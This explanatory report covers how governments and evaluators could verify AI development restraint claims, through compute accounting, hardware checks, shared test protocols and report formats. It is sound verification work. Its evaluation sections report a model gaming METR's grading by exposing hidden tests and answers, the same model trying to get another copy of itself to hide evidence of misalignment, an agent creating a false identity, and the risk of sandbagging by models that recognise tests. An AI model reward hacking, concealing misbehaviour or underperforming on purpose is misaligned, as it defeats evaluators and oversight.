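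*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining records fixed in advance, random samples and isolated repetition because this keeps the extra computing small. If false entries covered 16% of Arden's chip-hours, 18 samples would have a 95% chance of including one. In a fleet of a million chips, false entries might cover only 1.6% of chip-hours, and the same chance would require 186 samples. The evaluator has to draw samples by chip-hour rather than by job, or it could miss a few large forbidden jobs among thousands of small ones, as in the earlier example of the auditor who opened jobs at random.

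The evaluator also needs evidence that the records describe everything the cluster did. Some of it could come from network taps, which are devices that copy the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for a device that would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that auditors could later compare that data with the declared work. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $500,000 for a $5 billion data centre. Tapping the much heavier traffic between the chips inside would be harder.

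Electrical sensors could cover more chips without accessing the developer's data. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. Earlier detectors learned from examples of training, and some performed much worse when a developer disguised the work in an unfamiliar way. Kimpson's detector learned only from permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training mixed into ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

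These results are impressive, but they come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of a large commercial one. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Evaluators could not investigate each one, but to check a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP they would need only the total time that looked like training. The detector also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. Kimpson found that a bad recording can leave the detector unable to detect training while it appears to work normally, so evaluators would have to supervise the recording and then test the detector with known training.

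Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a group of chips answering customers' questions mostly receives and sends text. An inspector could therefore let chips communicate freely within small groups but limit the bandwidth between groups. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tested this idea on AI chips and found that bandwidth limits affect training and ordinary use differently. The evaluator would not have to see any code, but Arden would have to reconfigure its data centre and accept that those chips could not train large models until someone removed the limits.

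Hardware attestation would provide the most precise evidence if it worked well enough. Current Nvidia chips can prove that they are genuine and have up-to-date security software, as Aarne explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*. But an attestation that one job ran in a secure enclave doesn't prove that the chip did nothing else that month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation needs more research before regulators can rely on it. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the current versions.

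*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a separate secure processor beside each AI chip, which could check the chip's work and release only agreed facts about it. Manufacturers have not yet built this hardware.

### What the main verification reports concluded

Two long reports from 2025 and a slightly earlier one review these methods. They agree on most of the technology but differ in how pessimistic they are about using it.

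In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. They found that most of the mechanisms needed years of research, but argued that governments could make up for much of the missing technology if they were willing to admit inspectors. Baker and colleagues looked for ways to reveal less to the inspectors. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assumed a worst case in which developers can train efficiently across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and the agreement covers secret military work.

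| Report | Main proposals | Ready at the time | Main costs | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Track chips, repeat declared work, limit connections between chips | Physical inspections | Trusted data centres and control of the chip supply chain | High now, since inspectors and cameras replace missing technology |
| Baker and colleagues | Six layers: chip security features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews, national intelligence | The three layers that rely on people | Sensors, taps and trusted clusters, and perhaps replacement chips | Devices collect sensitive data, but secure computers release only the results |
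| Harack and colleagues | Special checking hardware in data centres, plus one data centre that both sides have verified | Nothing adequate for rules on data-centre computing | Building and installing the hardware | Low enough, they hope, for military users |

Harack and colleagues judged that governments could not yet verify rules about data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. Checking Arden's claim before 2030 may still be possible. A 180-day limit on one company's civilian data centres is much narrower than the agreements Harack and colleagues had in mind, and Baker and colleagues note that evaluators can skip or simplify some steps for narrow claims. The reports' agreement is also weaker support than it appears, because they share contributors. Miles Brundage worked on both 2025 reports, and Scher also contributed to the one by Harack and colleagues.

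The six layers of Baker and colleagues are useful because they fail for different reasons. A fault in a chip's security features would not affect a power meter, and an engineer could report a secret run without either. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of revealing the same breach, together they would have an 88% chance. But adding layers helps only if they cover the place where the breach happens. Suppose that taps, sensors and repeated work give the evaluators a 95% chance of catching a run in Arden's declared data centres, but they have only a 30% chance of discovering an undeclared one. Arden would use the undeclared site, and adding a fourth device to the declared ones would not raise the chance of discovering it.

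### What changed in 2026

Engineers began building parts of these systems in 2026. Amodo is assembling a pilot that combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, and it has a prototype for limiting connections between chips. The start-up Lucid Computing has put instruments on servers in a research cluster for a government-funded team to attack. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures.

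An adversarial testbed is valuable because a method that works in a cooperative laboratory may not survive a determined opponent. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* lists the security of the computers that repeat the work, the installation of taps, and physical audits as "not on track". Attack tests on repeated computation had not begun. Within 18 months, Lucid wants to have a complete system in a working data centre and to have had paid experts try to break it. Lucid sells verification technology, so it has a reason to want more investment, but it also benefits from not making its field look worse than it is.

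For a claim beginning in early 2027, evaluators could use inspections, sales records, power meters, timing checks and job logs. They might also try repeating computations at one site. They should treat sensors on every chip and reliable attestation across a whole fleet as future options.

### Where the accounting runs out

When a model attempts tasks during reinforcement learning, the chips do the same kind of work as when it answers customers, so a sensor that distinguishes training from ordinary use may miss part of a training run. If the agreed cap includes that computing, the evaluators also have to find out whether the model's answers went to customers or back into training.

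Spreading a run across several sites gives evaluators more places to examine. The run still needs about 69 million chip-hours, and probably more because the connections are slower, so the accounting works the same way. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips could take part in a larger run, so an agreement that exempted small data centres might leave a serious gap.

If a developer rents computing abroad, the evidence can be outside both countries. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A bill in the US Congress would let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals. A location check would show that the chips were in Malaysia, for example, but not who was using them. Evaluators would need the cloud provider's customer records, and a provider in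 a third country has no duty to either side unless its own government joins the arrangement. The payments may be easier to find, because 69 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 each would cost about $140 million, which should appear in the developer's accounts.

Undeclared data centres are the hardest to rule out. On the figures used here, a hidden site would need about 16,000 chips to finish the run in 180 days by itself, and would draw around 22 megawatts, no more than some ordinary factories use. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on visits to individual facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider everything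 it knew about a country's nuclear capabilities. For AI, the equivalent would combine the records of declared data centres with satellite images, national intelligence and reports from employees.

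## Making tests by different evaluators comparable

Chip records can show how much computing Arden used, but evaluators have to test its models to check a ceiling on capability. Two competent evaluators can give the same model different scores. CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, noted this when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems, tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because it uses different instructions, supporting software and limits on how much text a model may produce. An official who compares a report on Arden with one on Boreal therefore needs to know how much of any gap in scores comes from the evaluators.

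### A shared test protocol

The two evaluators could settle ten items in writing before either of them runs a test.

| Item | What they write down | Must it match? |
|---|---|---|
| Model identity | Hash of the weights, version and reasoning setting | Yes for the reference model |
| Task set | The exact tasks and their versions | Yes for a shared core; extra tasks may differ |
| Language | Language of the instructions, tools and files | Yes for the shared core |
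| Tools | The software through which the model acts | May differ if disclosed |
| Elicitation budget | Tokens per attempt, fine-tuning, staff time spent on prompts | The minimum must match; settings may differ if disclosed |
| Safeguards | Whether refusals and classifiers are on or off | Yes |
| Number of runs | Attempts per task and in total | May differ if disclosed |
| Scoring | What counts as success, and who decides | Yes |
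| Cheating | What counts as cheating, and how it affects the score | Yes, unless both report every version |
| Statistical uncertainty | How they calculate the interval around a score | The method must match; the width may differ |

The evaluators' test setups have to match on an item if readers couldn't correct for a difference afterwards. If Evaluator B makes half as many runs as Evaluator A, its result is less certain by a known amount, so the evaluators only need to disclose how many runs they made. But their safeguard settings have to match, because readers can't use a score obtained with safeguards on to work out what the model would have scored with them off.

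Elicitation needs a more flexible rule, because settings that help one model perform well may make another perform worse. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI followed the developer's recommendations on settings such as temperature (how random a model's choices are). It kept the token budgets and the agent software (the program that lets a model use tools) consistent across models. Evaluator A and Evaluator B could do the same, with a token budget large enough that neither can pass a model by making little effort to elicit its capabilities.

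CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, to rule out errors in its set-up. Each evaluator could start by reproducing a known score, preferably on a task that uses tools, because a model can answer science questions well even if the hacking tools in the set-up are broken.

An open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, would be the best reference model. Both evaluators can download the same file, compare hashes and run it on their own computers without asking permission. The developer of a model that is only available online could change it between the two tests or refuse access to one side.

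### Calibration with a reference model

Suppose Evaluator A gives Arden's model 100 hacking tasks and it completes 30, while Evaluator B finds that Boreal's model completes 45 out of 100. Boreal's model seems to be ahead by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 13 points, so the lead looks statistically significant.

Both evaluators then test the same reference model. Evaluator A finds 40 successes in 100 and Evaluator B finds 55, although the weights are identical. Evaluator B's method produces scores 15 points higher, perhaps because it gives models more time. Each developer's model is 10 points below the reference model as its own evaluator measured it, so the calibrated gap is

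(45 − 55) − (30 − 40) = 0.

The apparent lead has disappeared, but the evaluators have not shown that the models are equally capable. All four scores contain random error. A success rate *p* from *n* runs has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances add if the errors are independent. The 95% interval for the calibrated gap is therefore plus or minus

1.96 × √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 100] ≈ 0.19,

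or 19 points. Boreal's model could still be 15 points ahead. Narrowing the interval to 5 points would take about 1,450 runs on each of the four tests. The evaluators could save work by testing the reference model many thousands of times in advance. Its error would then be negligible, and about 700 runs on each developer's model would be enough.

This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. An evaluator that has a model attempt 50 tasks 29 times each gets 1,450 runs. Those runs show precisely how well the model does on those 50 tasks, but much less about its hacking ability in general, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again for the same reason. Good tasks are also scarce. CAISI's own hacking test, CTF-Archive-Diamond, has 285 tasks.

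Calibration also assumes a constant offset: Evaluator B's method raises the score of Boreal's model by as much as it raises the reference model's. A constant offset in percentage points is implausible for very high or low scores. With a 15-point offset, a model that scores 5% with Evaluator A would score 20% with Evaluator B, four times as much.

CAISI avoids this problem with a scale adapted from the way psychologists score exams. A model with ability *θ* completes a task of difficulty *δ* with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)). If Evaluator B's method made every task easier by the same amount on this scale, the model that scored 5% would score about 9%. The choice of scale hardly affects the worked example, where all the scores are near the middle, but it matters for a ceiling on capability, because evaluators expect low scores there.

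Neither scale helps if a change in method affects some models more than others. METR (2026) found such a case when it revised the tasks it uses to estimate a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. If GPT-4 had been the only reference model, evaluators would have corrected GPT-5's score in the wrong direction. Evaluators should therefore use several reference models, including some about as capable as the models they are comparing.

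### What the joint exercises found

Government institutes have practised testing together in three exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes as a "proof-of-concept" on a single model. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second, on testing in different languages. The network presented it in Paris in February 2025, and the joint account is *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), published under the network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains that the second exercise measured how well models followed safety rules, and that Australia, Canada, the European Union, France,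 Kenya and South Korea also took part.

The third exercise, on AI agents, is the most useful for designing a protocol. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the same nine participants as the second exercise. Neither the United States nor China is among them, although Mandarin was one of the test languages and the testers used an American version of one hacking test.

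Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes wrote 156 tasks in English and translated them into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a false identity, and others hid a malicious instruction in a file that the agent had to read. Singapore ran two models through all the tasks with simulated tools, and people marked the results in each language. The larger model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 14% to 35%.

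Two other AI models marked the same results. One disagreed with the human markers in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI markers were usually more lenient than the human markers, but in Mandarin both were stricter. If Evaluator A tested Arden in English and Evaluator B tested Boreal in Mandarin, and both relied on AI markers, the errors could push the two scores in opposite directions.

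Translation can also change what a test measures. The smaller model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English at protecting sensitive information. Canadian researchers who analysed the Farsi results found that the models only seemed safer because they were worse at using the tools they needed to cause harm. Two evaluators should therefore run the shared tasks in one language, and then test each model in the language it is most capable in, which may well be Chinese for Boreal's model.

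In the other half of the exercise, testers from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open-weight models hacking problems from two sets, Cybench with 40 tasks and Intercode with 79. (The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) announced the EU's part.) The testers made ten attempts at each task, then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of problem set had the largest effect on the success rate. Removing one tool or rewording the agent's instructions made no significant difference, which gives some support for letting evaluators use different tools if they disclose them. But the testers tried only two variations of each kind, and removing a tool might matter more for a stronger model that could make better use of it.

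When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the average Intercode score of the model they called E fell by 39%, while model F was much less sensitive. (The summary of the findings reverses the two models, apparently by mistake.) An evaluator who used F as the reference model would have seen little sign that a high temperature was lowering E's score.

Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. On Cybench, model E used up its budget in about 81% of its failed attempts, but mostly by repeating ideas that had already failed. Seah and colleagues warn that a stronger model might use the extra tokens well, so a low budget could understate what it can do. They recommend first finding where more tokens stop helping a comparable model.

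Some failures had nothing to do with the models. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. In one task, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Such mistakes are dangerous when checking a ceiling because they make a capable model look incapable. Before counting any failures, each evaluator should confirm that somebody can complete every task on the evaluator's own system.

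### American and Chinese results for the same model

CAISI, an American government body, and DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reached different conclusions about how capable DeepSeek V4 is. CAISI tested the model in April 2026 on nine sets of tasks in hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated that V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

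The two organizations disagreed mainly because they chose different tests. CAISI got the same result as DeepSeek on GPQA-Diamond, which both used. V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On PortBench, for example, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited V4, or training on public questions may have raised V4's scores. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have dropped the ones V4 did well on.

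A Chinese official would still have reasons to question CAISI's result. CAISI built PortBench itself and keeps it private, so a Chinese evaluator cannot repeat the test. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score of 32% from only part of the test. DeepSeek's figures are not independent either, since a developer has a commercial reason to make its model look strong. A restraint agreement would reverse that incentive. If the ceiling were just above GPT-5, V4 would comply according to CAISI's results but not according to DeepSeek's, so DeepSeek would prefer CAISI's lower estimate.

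For a proper parallel evaluation, a body such as Shanghai AI Laboratory could test V4 on the public tasks with CAISI's token budgets, and both evaluators could also test an American open-weight model. They could publish their scores on the public tasks separately from those on their private tests. If the evaluators agreed on the public tasks but disagreed on the private tests, officials would know that the private tests caused the disagreement.

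### The three scores of GPT-5.6 Sol

Even one evaluator can get very different scores from one set of results, as METR found in June 2026 when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR used more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

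| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The usual rule put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6. If a restraint agreement had set a ceiling of 48 hours, an evaluator using that rule would have reported compliance, while one who counted cheating as success would have reported a breach. Leaving the cheating out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

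The right scoring rule depends on the claim being tested. If a model copies a hidden answer, counting the attempt as a success would exaggerate its programming ability, because it has not shown that it can write the program. But counting the attempt as a failure could hide a breach of the ceiling, because the model might have been able to write the program honestly. If the ceiling concerns hacking, breaking into the marking system is itself some evidence of ability. The best solution is to fix the flaw and run the task again. Until the evaluators have done that, they should report all three figures.

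METR also thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators using the same scoring rule might still see different amounts of cheating. METR relied partly on test scores that OpenAI supplied when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other models. A rival government would want an evaluator it trusted to repeat those tests.

Uncertainty is large even when cheating is not the cause. Lee (2026) explained in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. No evaluator could use that result to confirm that Opus 4.6 was below a ceiling of 48 hours.

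Harder tasks would help, but they can be difficult to mark consistently. On 20 November METR published new results on abilities relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research than a coding puzzle is, but success depends on the marker's opinion. If Evaluator A and Evaluator B use them to check a limit on automated research, each should mark a random sample of the other's results without seeing the first mark.

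### Models that recognise a test

Evaluators who check a ceiling rely on a model's failures, so sandbagging (failing on purpose) could mislead them badly. Suppose a model could complete half of a set of hacking tasks, but recognises 80% of them as tests and deliberately fails those. It will score 10%. Extra runs would make the evaluators more confident in that wrong figure. Calibration wouldn't help if the reference model always tries its best, and Evaluator B could be fooled in the same way as Evaluator A.

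There is good evidence that models sometimes recognise tests. METR saw "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, which also reasoned about METR's test environment. OpenAI told METR about cases in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. In the fraud tests that Seah and colleagues described, testers noticed at least seven English-language cases in which an agent seemed to know it was in a simulation. One agent submitted an application under a false identity it had created, while advising the user to use such simulations responsibly.

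Neither METR nor Seah and colleagues reported that a model had failed on purpose. Sol's cheating raised its score, and the agent that created the false identity looked more dangerous than it might have been in real life. These cases show that some models can recognise a test and that at least one has tried to conceal misbehaviour. A model that did both to keep its score below a ceiling would be much harder to catch than Sol was.

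METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably have caught worse behavior too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR concluded that a traditional test before release cannot settle whether a model has done so, and that evaluators need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

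With that access, Evaluator A could compare Arden's test results with its records of internal use. If a model fails to find simple software flaws in a test but finds difficult ones every week for Arden's engineers, the test result is wrong. Evaluators can also check whether a model fails easy tasks but completes harder ones of the same kind. Or they can fine-tune it on a few correct solutions and see whether its score rises by more than so little training should explain. Realistic tools also reduce the risk. Seah and colleagues recommend copying the formats of popular websites and programs, so that agents have fewer clues that they are in a simulation.

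Another defence is to use tasks that the developer and model have never seen, which are harder to prepare for. But two evaluators can compare their results most easily if they use the same tasks. They could therefore use the shared core to compare models and add private tasks to look for hidden abilities. If a model did much worse on the shared core than on private tasks of similar difficulty, the evaluators would have good reason to investigate.

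### Which tests rivals can share

The two governments may be able to agree on subjects for testing without much difficulty. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, analysed 44 policy and company documents from the two countries and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, before the current US administration took office. Governments that share a concern about reliability would also still have much to settle before they could agree on a particular hacking test.

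Exchanging the tests themselves is riskier than exchanging a protocol for running them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concluded that research on verification and shared protocols may be well suited to cooperation between rivals, but warned that tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities involve sensitive information that could leak. A protocol can be useful without this information, since token budgets and scoring rules do not help anyone make a weapon. Bucknall and colleagues give an example from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, which it could explain without revealing how its weapons worked.

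Rivals can freely share tasks that are already public, such as Cybench, although developers may have trained their models on them. Sharing a private programming task is safe, but the task loses much of its value once Boreal can practise on it. The evaluators could commit to their private tasks by exchanging hashes of them, and retire each task once they have revealed it. For hacking, they could share artificial puzzles or flaws that software companies have already fixed. Sharing a task built on an unknown flaw in real software would give the other side a way to attack that software.

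Neither evaluator should share its most sensitive biological tasks with the other. They can still use calibration to make a rough comparison if both test the same open-weight models on their own secret tasks and report only how far the developer's model scores above or below them. But the constant-offset assumption is weakest when the tasks differ, so the result could not settle a close case. Even a score can be sensitive, because a thief could use it to decide which model to steal, so the evaluators may prefer to report only whether a model is above the ceiling.

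Bucknall and colleagues also worry about backdoors in software that rivals develop together. The Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another, offers a possible solution. The observed country could inspect the aircraft to make sure it carried only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft. Arden could similarly inspect Evaluator B's test program before it runs, or supply a program that Evaluator B has examined. CAISI and the hacking testers in the joint exercise already used the same evaluation software, Inspect, so the two sides would not have to write a program from scratch.

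## Reporting results, limits and redactions

Officials in Country B will not see most of what Evaluator A saw at Arden. They have to decide from a written report whether Boreal should continue its own pause, and Arden may have removed the most informative pages. To weigh the result, they need to know how likely the evaluation was to catch a breach.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the officials think there is a 20% chance that Arden broke its promise. Suppose also that the evaluation has a false-alarm rate of 5%, so one honest developer in 20 would be wrongly accused. If the detection probability is *d*, Bayes' rule gives the chance of a breach after a clean report as

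0.20 × (1 − *d*) / [0.20 × (1 − *d*) + 0.80 × 0.95].

The chance falls to about 2.6% if *d* is 90%, but only to 15.6% if *d* is 30%, in which case the officials have learned very little. Both evaluators might still write, "We found no evidence of a breach."

Weak evaluations also make accusations less convincing. If an evaluation has a 90% chance of detecting a breach, a report of one raises the officials' estimate of the probability of a breach from 20% to 82%. If the chance of detection is 30%, the same report raises their estimate only to 60%, and Country B would be wise to ask for confirmation before Boreal resumed training.

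A second clean report lowers the estimate from 15.6% to about 12% if it comes from an independent evaluator, meaning one that could catch what the first missed, that also has a 30% detection probability. Suppose instead that both evaluators examine the same three data centres. They would recognise any forbidden run there, but such a run would have only a 30% chance of being at those sites. If Evaluator A finds nothing, Evaluator B will almost certainly find nothing either, and the estimate stays at about 15.6%. Evaluator B would do better to examine Arden's rented computers.

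Adding weak evaluations is an inefficient substitute for running one good one. The officials would need eight independent clean reports from evaluations with a 30% detection rate to be as reassured as they would be by a single clean report from one with a 90% rate. Even if Arden were honest, the eight evaluations would also carry about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one false accusation.

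Evaluators could estimate their detection probability with a drill in which a few people at Arden hide mock forbidden runs and the evaluators look for them. If they find 6 of 20, the estimate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. A clean report would then leave the chance of a breach between 11% and 19%. That range would be too low if a real cheater used a hiding place that nobody thought of for the drill.

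### A common report

Evaluator A and Evaluator B could both fill in the ten entries below. The example is an invented report on Arden's promise to start no new training run for six months.

| Entry | What the evaluator writes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The exact wording that both sides agreed on | "Arden started no new training run between 1 January and 30 June" |
| Period and sites | The dates and places the evaluator examined | All six months at three data centres |
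| Access requested and refused | Every request, the answer and the developer's reason | Arden withheld the logs of a fourth, rented site because of a customer's contract |
| Methods | What the evaluator did, in enough detail for someone to repeat it | Matched job lists to chip-hours, repeated 18 samples, interviewed 20 engineers |
| Results | What the evaluator found, including anything it couldn't explain | No forbidden run, but two jobs lacked records |
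| Uncertainty | Detection probability, false-alarm rate and the reasons for both | 80% to 90% at the three sites, close to zero at the fourth |
| Untested questions | What a reader might wrongly assume the evaluator checked | Whether a partner company trained a model for Arden |
| Redactions and their effect | What the developer removed, and which conclusions depended on it | Arden removed job descriptions; the result doesn't depend on them |
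| Conflicts of interest | Money, shares, past jobs, free services and duties to a government | Country A pays the evaluator; one team member used to work for Arden |
| Expiry date | When readers should stop relying on the result | 30 September, or earlier if Arden resumes training |

METR already includes several of these entries in its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents used inside four American developers, begins with the dates of the assessment and a statement that, except where METR noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In its review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed public and non-public evidence separately, so readers can see what an outsider could check.

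An evaluator can judge the effect of a redaction only if it has seen the missing text. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. For the February 2026 risk report, METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to exclude non-public evidence. Arden's evaluators should state whether they think each redaction was justified and whether it affected their conclusions.

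The entry on conflicts of interest should cover more than payment. METR's *Featured Research* page discloses that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments but has received access and tokens (free use of models) from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The access may matter more than the tokens, because an evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation for its next study has a reason to avoid offending that developer.

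A report needs an expiry date because its evidence gets old. Suppose a strong evaluation leaves a 2.6% chance of a past breach, and Arden has a 2% chance of starting a forbidden run each month after the evaluator leaves. After six months, the chance that Arden has broken its promise is about 14%. The officials would then know little more than they would from a new clean report by an evaluator with a 30% chance of detecting a breach.

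### METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic

The most detailed recent outside report on an AI developer is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from using AI in its research, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

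METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs and interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic supplied free tokens, and METR used most of them to analyse data.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes extracts describing METR's access to Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic shared test scores for unreleased models, records of training computation and efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and documents about research that agents had done on their own. METR also met frequently with two researchers it considered Anthropic's best-informed on the subject. The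 interviews excluded some especially sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that not everyone on METR's team agreed, but most of the staff on the project thought a doubling was likely.

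This estimate rested mainly on the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine scores from many tests. METR estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reported that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer, and suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A report on a restraint claim should likewise give the range of estimates from different methods alongside the statistical interval.

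METR's access to unreleased models changed the result. Anthropic gave a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's figure was higher because it included new, unreleased Anthropic models. Mowshowitz noted that with only the public models, one could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump. An evaluator with only a customer's access to Arden could miss an acceleration in the same way.

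METR guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun increasing its training compute faster. Rodriguez said in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode about the assessment, that other causes, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, may have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it had lasted.

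Employees gave much larger estimates in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's productivity is not the pace of a whole company. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait a week for an experiment to finish.

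METR found no shortage of computation, data or new ideas that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its view of these bottlenecks several times as it received more information. It also warned that the 1.9 figure could be too high, either because the AECI favours tasks that are easy to mark or because Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow, and could be too low if some growth rates had risen further in recent months.

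### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted the public version, removing a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

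The redactions affected some conclusions more than others. Readers can still examine the AECI estimate and disagree with how METR calculated it. They are much less able to check the 80% attributed to AI because, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that number. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. An evaluator should therefore record the effect of redactions separately for each conclusion.

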